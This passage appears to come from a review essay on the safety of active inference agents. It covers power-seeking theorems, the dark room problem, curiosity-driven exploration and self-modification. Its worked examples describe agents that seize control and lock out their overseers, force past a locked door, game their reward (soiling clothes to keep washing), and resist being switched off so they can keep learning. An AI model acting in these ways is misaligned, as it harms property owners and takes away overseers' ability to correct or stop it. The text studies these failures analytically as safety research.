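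This limit fairly applies to the regulator example too. Taking over a boiler house isn't a global catastrophe, and the calculation doesn't show that the regulator would gain by going further. Once it reaches 99.9%, more control would worsen its score unless it could use that control sparingly. But an agent that locks out the people responsible for it is not safe by construction, even if it poses no threat to humanity.

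Thorstad also questions whether it matters what an agent would do if someone shuffled its values. Suppose Thorstad assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the numbers would make robbery attractive, but that doesn't mean Thorstad came close to having those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would add harmful permutations without making harm more likely.

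The objection is especially strong when a designer writes the preferences by hand, because someone who gives "warm" a probability of 0.999 was not close to giving that number to "cold". It is weaker when an agent learns its preferences, since learning can go wrong in ways that nobody chose. It doesn't apply to the regulator, which seeks control because of one fixed and sensible-looking preference. The critics' case against active inference is therefore stronger when it starts from a particular target and world than when it starts from the theorems.

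Another of Thorstad's objections uses a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Perhaps agents would go there, in which case designers have an easy way to make them harmless. Or perhaps a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep is much like being off, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

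An active inference agent can behave in the second way. Suppose the designer gives the "off" state a preferred probability of 10%, then splits it into 1,000 dream states with 0.01% each. If each state has one plan that reliably leads to it, an agent that chooses plans by a softmax with a precision of one enters Dreamland 10% of the time, as often as it would have switched off before the split. This supports Thorstad's suspicion of counting the extra states.

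Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also considers an earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. In their model, an agent strips resources from a region it cares about whenever what it gains elsewhere exceeds the most that region could matter to it. Thorstad suggests several fixes, including bounded utility and risk aversion. A bound limits what the agent can gain elsewhere. But the regulator's score is already bounded, since risk can't go below zero, and with a 99.9% target the regulator still seizes control. It does so for a small potential gain because nothing in its preferences counts against the takeover. A bound helps only if the designer also gives the agent a reason to leave other people's things alone.

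### When near-total control is within reach

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original argument. Tarsney agrees that the earlier theorems depend on narrow assumptions, such as an agent that adds up discounted rewards over time, and uses a more general model instead. In this model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events, maximising the expected value of a utility function over final outcomes. The utility function is random and doesn't favour any outcome in advance, which represents ignorance about the agent's goals.

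Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent goal in this setting, but that this result often predicts little. Many options can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants, because each may offer better routes to different outcomes. The prediction is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power would help with almost any goal.

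Tarsney's proof assumes agents that maximise expected utility, so it doesn't cover agents that match a distribution, but the point about near-absolute power still applies to them. An agent that could bring about any mixture of outcomes could match any preference distribution exactly, and its risk would then be zero. Without that power, an agent running normally has zero risk only if its target happens to match the outcomes it produces, as the 99% target does for the regulator.

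## The dark room thought experiment

The arguments about control suggest that an active inference agent might do too much, but an older objection suggests that it would do nothing. If an agent acts only to minimise surprise, it should find a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected happens, and stay there. The online discussion *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy* quotes a 2009 passage in which Friston and collaborators recall that friends and colleagues invariably responded, "I should just close my eyes or head for a dark room".

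Philosophers and psychologists mostly treat the dark room as a puzzle about why people and animals don't stay in one. For safety, the room has some appeal, because an agent that stayed there would have little reason to take anyone's resources. So it matters why agents leave the room and whether they remain at all passive afterwards.

### Surprise relative to a model

The classic treatment is *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), which is written as a conversation. Thornton, the information theorist, poses a dilemma about the probabilities an agent needs to calculate surprise. If the agent uses the raw frequencies of its sensations, the dark room is the best place to be. If theorists can give the agent any interpretation of the world they like, they can always find one that makes its behaviour unsurprising, and the theory becomes true by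 definition.

Friston answers by separating the entropy of the sensations themselves, H(s), from average surprise under a particular model, H(s|m). H(s) is low in a dark room whoever is inside. H(s|m) depends on the model, m, which includes the creature's body and evolved expectations as well as what it has learned. A creature that expects food and light finds a dark room very surprising and leaves, while cave-dwelling animals, whose models expect darkness, stay. Friston accepts that this is a tautology, because it amounts to saying that dark-room agents exist wherever agents can survive in dark rooms. He calls the tautology deliberate and compares it to the one in natural selection.

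Thornton replies with the example of four robot cameras at a football stadium. All four minimise surprise and see a blob of pink, but they assign probabilities differently. The first assigns a low probability to pink objects in a stadium and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. The third expects texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth understands football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees. Since all four minimise surprise, minimising surprise can't be what would make one of them a good or safe camera operator.

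Friston says that evolution, or a designer, would select the model with the lowest average free energy. Clark objects that someone first has to specify the job and the period over which to average. According to Friston, the job is to keep free energy low over time. For an animal, that roughly means staying alive. For a camera, the selected model might be the second robot's, which finds almost nothing surprising and never moves, so a designer who wants footage of the match has to choose on other grounds.

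### Explanation or stipulation

In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the objection to predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind's core aim is to minimise errors in its predictions. They first argued that hunger would give an agent that cares only about prediction errors no reason to leave the room, because hunger is highly predictable. Someone lying in the dark can foresee getting hungrier and then dying.

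Sun and Firestone agree that Friston's answer would get the agent out of the room, but they doubt that it explains anything. The psychologist B. F. Skinner held that reinforcement explains behaviour, and when people did things that nobody rewarded, such as talking to themselves, he said they were reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky replied that this was either false or so flexible that it could explain any behaviour. Sun and Firestone see the same danger in saying that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't linger there, since the same reasoning would say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still.

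Critics also ask why a failed prediction should lead to action. A thirsty agent that predicts it will drink can look for water, or it can drop the prediction, which may be easier. If it couldn't revise the prediction, it would have to drink, but people sometimes go without water because it is unsafe or because they are fasting. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, attributes the difficulty to the theory's small set of basic concepts, which doesn't include desires, drives or reward signals.

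In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) reply that predictions differ in precision, meaning how much confidence the agent places in them. Some predictions about the body have high precision from birth, so an animal goes on expecting adequate blood glucose throughout a famine and keeps foraging. Other predictions gain precision through habit or from other people. In a hunger striker, an ideological expectation temporarily takes priority over the body's expectations. Agents also come to expect progress in reducing their prediction errors, which draws them to rich environments. Van de Cruys and colleagues say the theory makes highly testable claims once the organism and its niche are specified.

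In a rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone add an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room. An agent whose fixed predictions concern only its body should be content to stay in this "Homeostatic Room", yet people would still want to leave. Theorists could add optimistic predictions about seeing friends and going on hikes, but which predictions count as optimistic depends on what someone wants, so this reintroduces desires into the theory. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) defends the free energy principle but also criticises the appeal to optimism, because an agent that sought out dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" about finding them.

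Sun and Firestone's other example is someone who predicts drinking too much on a night out and brings less cash to prevent it. If predictions fulfilled themselves, this prediction should make the person drink more. An artificial agent can avoid the problem by storing its preferences separately from its forecasts, as the greenhouse controller does. But those preferences then work as a reward, so the agent leaves the dark room because of preferences its designer stipulated.

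### Curiosity as a way out

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) give another answer in *Curious Inferences*. To keep surprise low over the long run, an agent should learn about the world now, even if learning is surprising at first. They say it should therefore minimise expected free energy, which includes a term that favours gaining information, and that this term arises naturally from the mathematics. Such an agent would leave the dark room to explore.

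Sun and Firestone ask how long the long run is, since it might be a day, a lifetime or the history of a species. A vague horizon can accommodate almost any behaviour. They also mention terminally ill people who take an exciting trip, though they have little time left to benefit from better predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain riding rollercoasters or reading poetry "in the details", but argue that a framework should be judged by the testable models it generates.

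The claim that curiosity arises naturally is harder to defend. Three of the four researchers who wrote the letter argued otherwise in Millidge and colleagues' paper on expected free energy. The standard formula also doesn't guarantee curiosity. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent that prefers transitions it can predict with high certainty. Under the conventional rule it would stay in the least surprising region, so its designers changed a scaling parameter to make it explore. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* explains that in linear models with constant sensor noise, the agent learns the same amount from every action, so the information term can't affect its choice.

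### Two rooms

A made-up example separates the effects of preferences and curiosity. At each step, a robot can sit in a dark room, where it always sees darkness, or visit a workshop, where a courier has just left one of four equally likely parts on the bench. The robot can identify the part by looking, so a visit yields ln 4, or 1.39 nats, of information, while the dark room yields none.

The table shows the average surprise of what the robot would see, first under its own forecast and then under three sets of preferences. Lower scores are better. The last column subtracts the information the robot would gain in the workshop, so in the lower three rows it gives the workshop's expected free energy. The dark room's score stays the same because the robot learns nothing there.

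| Distribution used to measure surprise | Dark room | Workshop | Workshop minus information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's own forecast | 0.00 | 1.39 | 0.00 |
| Preferences: 20% darkness, 20% each part | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Preferences: 4% darkness, 24% each part | 3.22 | 1.43 | 0.04 |
| Preferences: 96% darkness, 1% each part | 0.04 | 4.61 | 3.22 |

If surprise is measured under the robot's own forecast, the robot stays in the dark room, as the objection predicts. Subtracting information gain from that surprise only makes the two rooms tie. The same holds for any pair of rooms like these, because an observation can't carry more information about the hidden state than its own unpredictability allows. The result is never below zero, and a perfectly dark room already scores zero.

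Planning further ahead doesn't give the robot a reason to leave, since the dark room scores zero at every later step too. Learning about the workshop would reduce future surprise only if the robot expected to end up there anyway. So the argument that an agent must be curious now to avoid surprise later fails for a robot that can count on staying in its room.

The robot leaves the dark room if its designer measures surprise under preferences instead of the forecast, unless it prefers darkness strongly enough to outweigh its curiosity. It leaves even if it has no preference among the five observations, because the room's predictability no longer counts as a reason to stay and the information gain makes leaving the better option. If the robot prefers seeing parts, it leaves even without curiosity.

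Suppose the designer gives darkness a preferred probability d and divides the rest equally among the parts. The robot leaves when d is below 20% without the information credit, or below 50% with it. Curiosity raises the threshold, but whether the robot leaves still depends on the d the designer chose. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) also credits expected free energy with solving the dark room problem, but the solution it describes depends on preferences, since a person doesn't expect to spend long periods in a dark room but a bat might.

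### Three problems under one name

*The Problems with Prediction* (Sims, 2017) divides the dark room problem into three problems. Critics doubt that the theory has empirical content, that it can specify a niche for the agent other than the dark room, and that it can explain how the agent explores and exploits that niche.

Friston deliberately treats the free energy principle as a tautology, which gives little reassurance that it has empirical content. Sims accepts that the principle may be trivial in some sense, but thinks it could still guide more specific theories, as the laws of physics do. Van de Cruys and colleagues have a better answer for particular agents, because fully specifying an organism and its niche yields predictions that could turn out wrong. An artificial agent and its environment are always fully specified, so anyone can check whether the agent leaves the dark room.

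Specifying the niche is harder. High-precision innate predictions would keep an animal out of the dark, but Sims asks where they come from and why evidence doesn't revise them. Sims's most promising answer is that evolution builds them into the body as well as the brain. A robot didn't evolve, so its niche is whatever distribution the designer writes for C. If the designer has frozen C, evidence doesn't change it.

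If the robot learns its preferences from what it observes, it may come to prefer staying in the dark room. Suppose it starts with a 4% preference for darkness, based on 100 past observations, and a fault then locks it in the dark for 92 steps. It has now seen darkness in 96 of 192 observations, so d is 50% and the robot is indifferent about leaving. After one more step in the dark, it would rather stay. Freezing the preferences prevents this, but it also gives the robot a motive that no experience can weaken.

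Seth and colleagues' reply addresses exploration most directly, though it depends on the choice of formula. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, by Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), had already separated the question of why agents avoid impoverished places from why they explore new ones. Sims uses their account of exploration, in which an agent visits several states when it values them about equally. In the two-room example, this would lead the robot to visit both rooms if it valued them about equally, but it wouldn't make it leave the dark room if it strongly preferred darkness.

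Sims also discusses a challenge from Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, who ask whether a wolf that eats deer because it is drawn to its ancestors' usual state would eat only its usual amount if deer suddenly became plentiful, and whether someone who had always been poor would refuse a winning lottery ticket. Animals do exploit windfalls, so these questions are awkward for a theory of animal behaviour. But a machine that took only its usual share would have the moderation that proponents of safe active inference hope for.

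Sims replies that the poor person would take the ticket, because a deeper expectation of staying fed or acquiring resources overrides the expectation of poverty. This is psychologically plausible, but it weakens the case for safety, because it explains the agent's use of opportunities by giving it a standing motive to acquire resources, which is the motive critics worry about.

### The cost of doing nothing

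An agent that stayed in the dark room would be useless. Something similar has happened in practice. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) rewarded language-model agents for predicting their next observation. Under one common training method, their predictions became almost perfect while their success at household tasks fell to zero.

Even the passive agent is harmless only under certain conditions. Suppose there is a 1% chance at each step that someone will open the dark room's door and let in light. The robot's average surprise is then 0.056 nats per step, or 56 nats over 1,000 steps. If it could bar the door, it would avoid all of this surprise, so it has a reason to control whatever might surprise it, as Kiefer's text predictor does.

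The robot has to be active to do useful work. If it chooses between the two rooms by a softmax over expected free energy, with a precision of one, it spends exactly the share d of its time in the dark. A designer who wants it in the workshop 99% of the time has to set d at 1%. Its safety there depends on what it does, which the dark room argument doesn't address. Preferences and curiosity make the agent useful by removing the inactivity that made it safe, so proponents can't cite that inactivity as a reason to consider the repaired agent safe.

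Proponents could reply that both repairs are bounded. A log-preference can't rise above zero, and an agent's uncertainty limits how much it can learn, here to at most 1.39 nats per visit. Curiosity also usually fades as an agent learns, although the courier's new deliveries sustain it in this example. The repaired agent might therefore be active without being insatiable. Simulations in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) offer some support. The active inference agents mostly stayed around a single food source, a strategy that scored well on both preferences and information.

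But the boiler regulator's score was also bounded, and the regulator still seized control when its target was 99.9%. Suppose the workshop's owner locks the door and the robot can force it open. With a 4% preference for darkness, getting into the workshop improves the robot's score by 3.18 nats per step. Under the softmax, the robot is 24 times as likely to force the door as not, because the score leaves out the damage and the owner's wishes. An agent that settles around one food source may cause less trouble than one that roams, but it also has a reason to defend that source.

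Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues that agents that maximise an internal reward also have dark rooms, which are whatever highly rewarding states they try to remain in. For example, a robot rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes might deliberately soil clean ones so that it can keep washing. This is an untested thought experiment, and it resembles ordinary reward hacking more than sitting in the dark. But it illustrates that an agent can stay where its score is best and still be busy and destructive, so the original dark room looks safe only because the best-scoring state there happens to be a quiet one.

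An active inference agent could have the laundry robot's problem too. Suppose it prefers to see dirty clothes come clean on 30% of steps. When the laundry basket is empty, doing nothing has a risk of 0.36 nats per step, while soiling just enough clothes to get back to 30% has a risk of zero. The agent would therefore have a reason to soil clothes, though fewer than a robot that maximised washing.

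## Theory of the information-seeking drive and its limits

Curiosity can lead an agent to leave the dark room, but only while the agent expects to learn something outside it. Whether the agent eventually stops expecting this depends on what kind of thing it is learning.

### Three kinds of information

*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between information about hidden states, about the parameters of the agent's model, and about the model's structure. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the first two with tea. Whether this cup contains milk is a question about a state, and what milky tea tastes like is a question about a parameter. Information about parameters is called novelty. The agent has to find out whether there is milk in each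 new cup, but after a few sips it more or less knows what milky tea tastes like.

Their simulations show the same difference. A simulated rat chooses between an arm with a small, certain reward and an arm with a larger, unreliable one. When it doesn't know the odds in the risky arm, it goes there to learn them. In one run the true odds were 50%. After ten trials the rat was confident of this and moved to the safe arm. In another task the odds switched at random between 75% and 25% from trial to trial, and a cue showed which applied. The rat checked the cue first on all 32 trials.

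The newest addition to the theory is a drive to seek information about structure, such as the rules of a game. Friston and colleagues use a game with three coloured balls, of which the agent can see only one at a time. If the centre ball is green, the correct answer is green. If it is red, the answer is the colour of the left ball, and if it is blue, the colour of the right ball. An agent that doesn't know this rule keeps a list of candidate rules and looks for the observation that would best distinguish them. It adopts a candidate once that candidate is ahead by 16 nats, which makes it about nine million times as probable as all the others together.

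All three kinds of information lower a plan's expected free energy.

### When curiosity fades

Suppose an agent has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. What it expects to learn from a toss is its uncertainty about the toss, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the bias:

value of a toss = H(toss) − E( H(toss | bias) )

For the first toss this is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats. Later tosses are worth less, about 1/(2n) nats for the nth, so the hundredth is worth about 0.005 nats. Friston and colleagues use the same approximation for novelty, where n is the number of times the agent has met the situation.

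The information gained from each toss shrinks towards zero, but the total grows without limit, roughly as half the natural logarithm of the number of tosses. It reaches 1.9 nats after 100 tosses, 4.2 after 10,000 and 6.5 after a million. There is always more to learn because the coin's bias is a number with endless decimal places, and finding each further place takes about a hundred times as many tosses.

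What the agent does depends on the next gain, because that is what it weighs against its preferences. If it dislikes tossing the coin by just 0.01 nats, it stops after about 50 tosses, although there is always more to learn. Other learning problems behave differently:

| What the agent is learning | Expected information |
|---|---|
| Which of ten known biases the coin has | At most 2.3 nats in total |
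| The exact bias of one coin | No limit, but ever more slowly |
| The bias of a new coin every 100 tosses | 1.9 nats per coin, for as long as the coins keep coming |

In the first row, the agent can't learn more than its initial uncertainty, which is the logarithm of ten. In the last row, the drive never fades because the world keeps changing.

An agent that can enlarge its own model can become curious again. Suppose it has tossed a coin a million times, then considers whether the bias depends on the day of the week. If it kept no record of the days, it now has seven unknown biases, and the first toss on each day is again worth 0.19 nats of information. Friston and colleagues leave open where an agent's candidate models should come from, and their agent starts out knowing everything about the game except the rule. But Da Costa and colleagues, in *Possible Principles*, want agents that discover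 the structure of the world for themselves. The closer agents come to doing this, the less a designer can rely on their curiosity fading.

### Why noise should not attract the agent

A curious agent might get stuck watching pure noise, since noise is always unpredictable. Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist who has studied agents that seek only knowledge, says in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) that one of his early designs had this flaw and might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

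*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains the difference between an entropy-seeking agent and its successor, the information-seeking agent. The first seeks observations it can't predict, so noise distracts it, while the second seeks observations that change its beliefs. A coin that the agent knows to be fair has an entropy of 0.69 nats per toss but an information gain of zero. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) describes the result as steering the agent towards diverse but predictable inputs.

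Expected free energy rewards information gain, so it should give the same protection, but only once the agent knows that the noise is random. If a screen has 1,000 pixels, each black or white with its own unknown odds, and the agent's model has a separate parameter for each pixel, the first look yields 193 nats of information. The hundredth still yields about 5, and the gain becomes negligible only after thousands of looks.

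The model may also represent the noise on the screen as a hidden state of the world that changes at every moment. Each look then reveals the current state. If the pixels are equally likely to be black or white, the agent gains 693 nats per look, and this gain never shrinks. The courier's random deliveries kept the robot coming back to the workshop in the same way. Orseau's later agent avoids this because it values only information about which environment it is in, whereas expected free energy also counts information about temporary states.

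The choice of formula matters here too, because the free energy of the expected future has no ambiguity term. If the agent's preferences don't favour any observation, only the entropy of what it will see remains, so it becomes the entropy-seeking agent and watches the static.

Practical agents also have to estimate information gain. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) reports that methods based on prediction error drift towards the more random parts of an environment. True information gain would prevent this, but according to the survey, it is hard to estimate efficiently and to use in difficult tasks. An agent built on a substitute that is easier to compute may therefore lose the protection that true information gain offers in theory.

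### The case for curiosity as a safety feature

Proponents can point out that every learning agent has to explore, and that the common alternative is to act at random sometimes. Schwartenbeck and colleagues switched off their simulated rat's novelty term in a task where the risky arm gave a reward 75% of the time. With little randomness in its choices, the rat never discovered that the risky arm was better, though it eventually developed a weak preference for that arm when it chose more randomly. Near dangerous machinery, an agent that explores at random takes risks regardless of whether they teach it anything. An agent that explores on purpose can stop once it has its answer, and it may find that asking someone is the quickest way to get it.

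This is an advantage over crude exploration, but reinforcement learning also has methods that direct exploration towards uncertain options, as Schwartenbeck and colleagues note.

The claim that exploration targets what matters is weaker. In the three-ball game, an agent that knew the rule looked at the centre ball, saw red, looked left and gave the right answer. Then, while repeating its answer, it looked at the ball on the right, which was irrelevant to the task. That glance did no harm, but it shows that the drive targets whatever the agent doesn't know, whether or not it is useful.

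Fading also has both benefits and drawbacks when an agent is learning what people want. Suppose an assistant asks its user for permission 100 times and always gets a yes. By the coin formula, asking again is worth about 0.004 nats, so a slight preference for not bothering the user is enough to stop it asking. If the user's wishes then change, an assistant whose model treats them as fixed won't find out by asking. A designer can keep questions worthwhile by making the model expect wishes to drift, but this also gives the assistant a lasting reason to watch its user.

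### Exploration that ends in destruction

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a theorem about where thorough exploration leads. The theorem covers reinforcement learners that are guaranteed to eventually do as well as anyone could from the position they are in. (An agent at the bottom of a pit meets this standard if nobody could get out.) This guarantee must hold in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The theorem also assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever.

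They prove that, with probability one, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself. They count the second outcome as incapacity, because an agent with ordinary powers in the real world could always find some way to destroy itself.

The proof depends on showing that the agent must keep trying every course of action. Suppose it tried one a million times and then gave up for good. In some possible environment that looks exactly like the real one up to that point, the next attempt would have brought maximal reward forever. An agent that is guaranteed to succeed in every environment can't ignore that possibility. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being fatal, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. One of the paper's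 three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, which an agent with this kind of optimality would have had to do.

This argument still applies to agents whose curiosity fades. Two of the agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss use expected information gain to decide when to explore. They have only a finite amount to learn, so they explore less and less often, but they still try everything infinitely often.

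But the theorem doesn't apply to a typical active inference agent. The greenhouse controller's model rules out almost every environment from the start, and the controller isn't guaranteed to find the best course of action. An agent that weighs information against its preferences can decide that it has learned enough. Cohen and colleagues say that reward maximisers that are optimal under their own beliefs can do this too. In their example, one action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The other gives nothing until some unknown date, which may never come, and 1 from then on. The agent tries the second action at the start. But if it tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it should conclude that the odds are 102 to 1 that the date will never come, and stop trying. Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable, given what happens to agents that don't stop.

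So in a dangerous world, proponents can have an agent that stops exploring or one that is sure to find the best option, but not one that does both. The way an agent selects plans can also lead it to try dangerous ones. If it samples plans from a softmax with a precision of one, it picks a plan that scores 10 nats worse than the alternative about once in every 22,000 decisions. Over enough decisions it will try every plan on its list, including any fatal ones, unless it dies first. This happens even if the agent has no drive to seek information. An agent that always takes the best-scoring plan avoids this problem.

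Cohen and colleagues also describe Mentee, a safer agent that explores by handing control to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that, in the limit, Mentee stops deferring and performs at least as well as the mentor. Mentee maximises reward, and its safety comes from the rule that the mentor explores in its place. An active inference agent has no such rule unless a designer adds one.

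### Agents that want only knowledge

If an active inference agent has flat preferences, meaning it prefers no observation to any other, only the information terms can distinguish one plan from another. Kiefer makes this point for information about hidden states. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposes a similar agent as a new model of intelligence. That agent has no reward, and its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible.

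In the interview with MIRI, Orseau argues that knowledge is harder to fake than reward, because an agent that plants a discovery for itself already knows what it will find. A knowledge-seeking agent therefore has no reason to tamper with its own sensors. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that its version of the agent also avoids inescapable traps, because there is nothing more to learn in them.

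The first property carries over to active inference only in part. With flat preferences, the greenhouse controller gains nothing by jamming the thermometer. But if it can set the temperature at random, with warm and cold equally likely, reading the thermometer afterwards gives it an expected 0.37 nats of information. This is more than under any of its other settings, because the controller has made the temperature uncertain, and it can do so repeatedly. Orseau's agent would gain nothing from this, since randomising the temperature at known odds doesn't help it learn what kind of world it is in.

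The second property has a drawback. Being switched off is also a trap for an agent that wants to learn, so the agent has a reason to prevent it for as long as it expects to learn more. It also has a use for better instruments, more energy and more freedom to experiment. Kiefer connects information-seeking with empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. An agent with more influence over the world can run more experiments on it. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), pure knowledge-seekers learn their environment more effectively because they focus on exploration. However, their objective does not penalise experiments that hurt people.

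### How much a nat of information is worth

Few designers would build an agent with flat preferences, so in practice an agent has to trade information off against preferred outcomes. The formula adds the two in nats, and the designer sets the exchange rate by choosing how many nats each outcome is worth. Schwartenbeck and colleagues set the best and worst outcomes in their maze 6 nats apart, and Friston and colleagues set a right and a wrong answer 8 nats apart. In Da Costa and colleagues' maze, where a dollar was worth a nat, the rewards were so large that 0.69 nats of information about which arm paid was negligible.

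Suppose the greenhouse controller finds a valve it has never used. Trying it is worth 0.19 nats, as much as the first toss of the coin, but has a 1% chance of flooding the greenhouse. Ignoring what the controller would learn from the flood itself, it will leave the valve alone only if it prefers an ordinary day to a flood by more than 19.3 nats. The designer therefore has to set the controller's preferences so that a flood is at least 240 million times less probable than an ordinary day. If the designer made it only a million times less probable, the controller would still try valves like this one, and sooner or later it would flood the greenhouse.

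The rate also changes with the size of the model. If trying the valve would reveal something about 1,000 unknown quantities instead of one, the trial would be worth 193 nats, and the controller would try it even if a flood were certain. A designer who gives an agent a richer model but keeps the old preferences therefore makes it more reckless. The starting assumptions also matter. Schwartenbeck and colleagues gave their rat starting counts of 0.25 for each outcome, whereas the coin example uses 1. By the coin formula, the lower counts raise the value of the first trial from 0.19 to 0.43 nats.

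Designers can turn curiosity down. Friston and colleagues mention that, once an agent has adopted a rule, one can multiply its counts by an arbitrarily high number such as 512 "to suppress novelty seeking". The agent then behaves as if it had already seen the rule hold hundreds of times. If the rule is wrong and the agent doesn't reconsider its decision to adopt it, after 100 failures in a row it still gives the rule a probability of 84%. Multiplying the information terms by a small weight would be cleaner, because it lowers the agent's curiosity without distorting its beliefs. The designer would also have to get that weight right, much like the exploration bonus of a reward maximiser.

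Even an agent with strong preferences usually has flat ones about most things, since no designer can list everything. The three-ball agent had no preference about which ball it looked at, so its curiosity determined the choice. If a household robot's designer never mentioned private letters, curiosity would likewise determine whether the robot opened a sealed envelope.

### Would the agent be wary of changing itself?

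In a self-published 2026 paper, *The Explosion Afraid of Itself*, Buteau argues that uncertainty makes an active inference agent reluctant to modify itself. If so, this reluctance would slow recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to become more capable.

The argument goes as follows. An agent that considers changing its own model has to predict what its successor will observe. Simulating the successor exactly would cost too much, so the agent makes a rough estimate and stays uncertain about what the successor will be like. Its uncertainty about the successor's observations then has two parts:

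total uncertainty = average noise + information that the observations carry about the successor

Buteau counts both parts as ambiguity, which raises expected free energy. The second part grows at least with the square of the change to the agent's perception, so large changes raise expected free energy disproportionately more than small ones. Changing the agent's preferences doesn't add ambiguity in this way, but it leads to different behaviour, which the agent scores as risk under its current preferences.

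The second part of the sum, the information that observations carry about an unknown part of the model, is what Friston and colleagues call novelty, and they subtract it. Suppose the greenhouse controller could swap its thermometer for one that is never wrong, but doesn't know whether the new one shows warmth as "1" or as "0". On Buteau's account, the new thermometer has 0.69 nats of ambiguity, compared with 0.33 for the old one, and this counts against the swap. With the novelty term included, the 0.69 nats cancel, because a single reading in a greenhouse known to be warm would settle the question. That leaves no ambiguity, which counts in favour of the swap. The restraint on changes to perception that Buteau describes therefore works for agents without a novelty term, but a curious agent may favour the same changes. Kapelko, by contrast, lists recursive self-improvement among the goals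 that curiosity or empowerment would produce, but doesn't derive this.

The risk part of the argument doesn't have this problem. An agent that judges a new set of preferences by its old ones will usually prefer to keep the old ones. Reward maximisers that judge changes by their current goals do the same, as Buteau acknowledges. The effect in Buteau's simulations is also small. The test agents were toy models with up to 1,738 parameters, and a radical change of preferences carried a penalty of about 0.007 nats for a typical agent. At the precision of 16 that Buteau used, that penalty makes the odds against the change only about 1.1 to one, though it would add up over a longer horizon. Changes to the agent's model of how the world works carried almost no penalty, so the agent is most free to improve the knowledge it plans with.

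Buteau concedes that the brake weakens when an agent expects to fail at what it wants, but considers this appropriate for an agent whose goals are good. Buteau also concedes that the brake resists improvements to bad preferences as much as damage to good ones, and that the simulations measure only the penalty an agent foresees. They do not test whether an agent that can choose its successor avoids the larger changes, which Buteau proposes as future work. Running that test both with and without the novelty term would be most informative.

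## Simulations and robots that use active inference

Researchers have built active inference agents that navigate grids, play arcade games and open lids. They mostly measured whether the agents succeeded, and hardly any set out to test safety. Their results are still relevant to the safety claims, because researchers can check in a working agent whether its preferences and information-seeking drive have the effects the theory predicts.

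### Preferences in a nine-tile grid

Torresan and colleagues compared preferences in a grid world of three tiles by three. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the bottom right. It always knows which tile it is on, but it has to learn what its four actions do. Each episode has five steps, so the agent makes four moves and chooses among 256 sequences of actions. Six of these reach the goal, by moving right twice and down twice in some order.

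Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one tile, while a soft one spreads it according to each tile's distance from the target. Some agents also had intermediate goals, set by a separate preference distribution for each step.

| Preferences | Intermediate goals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards |
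| Soft | Yes | Agents learned more slowly and fell short of 100% in several later episodes |
| Hard or soft | No | Success dropped sharply around episode 50, then recovered to at least 60% in most episodes |

The most successful agents settled on one route and learned less about the rest of the grid. Agents without intermediate goals eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a route, but they didn't test this.

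The agents without intermediate goals also sometimes rated failing sequences above successful ones, because they had rarely tried the failing ones and didn't know where they led. A vague forecast has a lower risk than a confident forecast of the wrong tile, because the vague forecast is closer to a hard preference. This error matters for the claim that risk makes agents cautious.

Suppose a hard preference assigns a probability of 92% to the goal and 1% to every other tile. The risk is 4.61 nats if the agent is certain that it will be on a wrong tile, and 1.91 nats if it has no idea where it will be. An agent that knows a successful route is certain of being on a wrong tile after each of its first three moves, so the route's total risk is 13.9 nats, compared with 7.6 nats for a sequence of moves whose results it can't predict at all.

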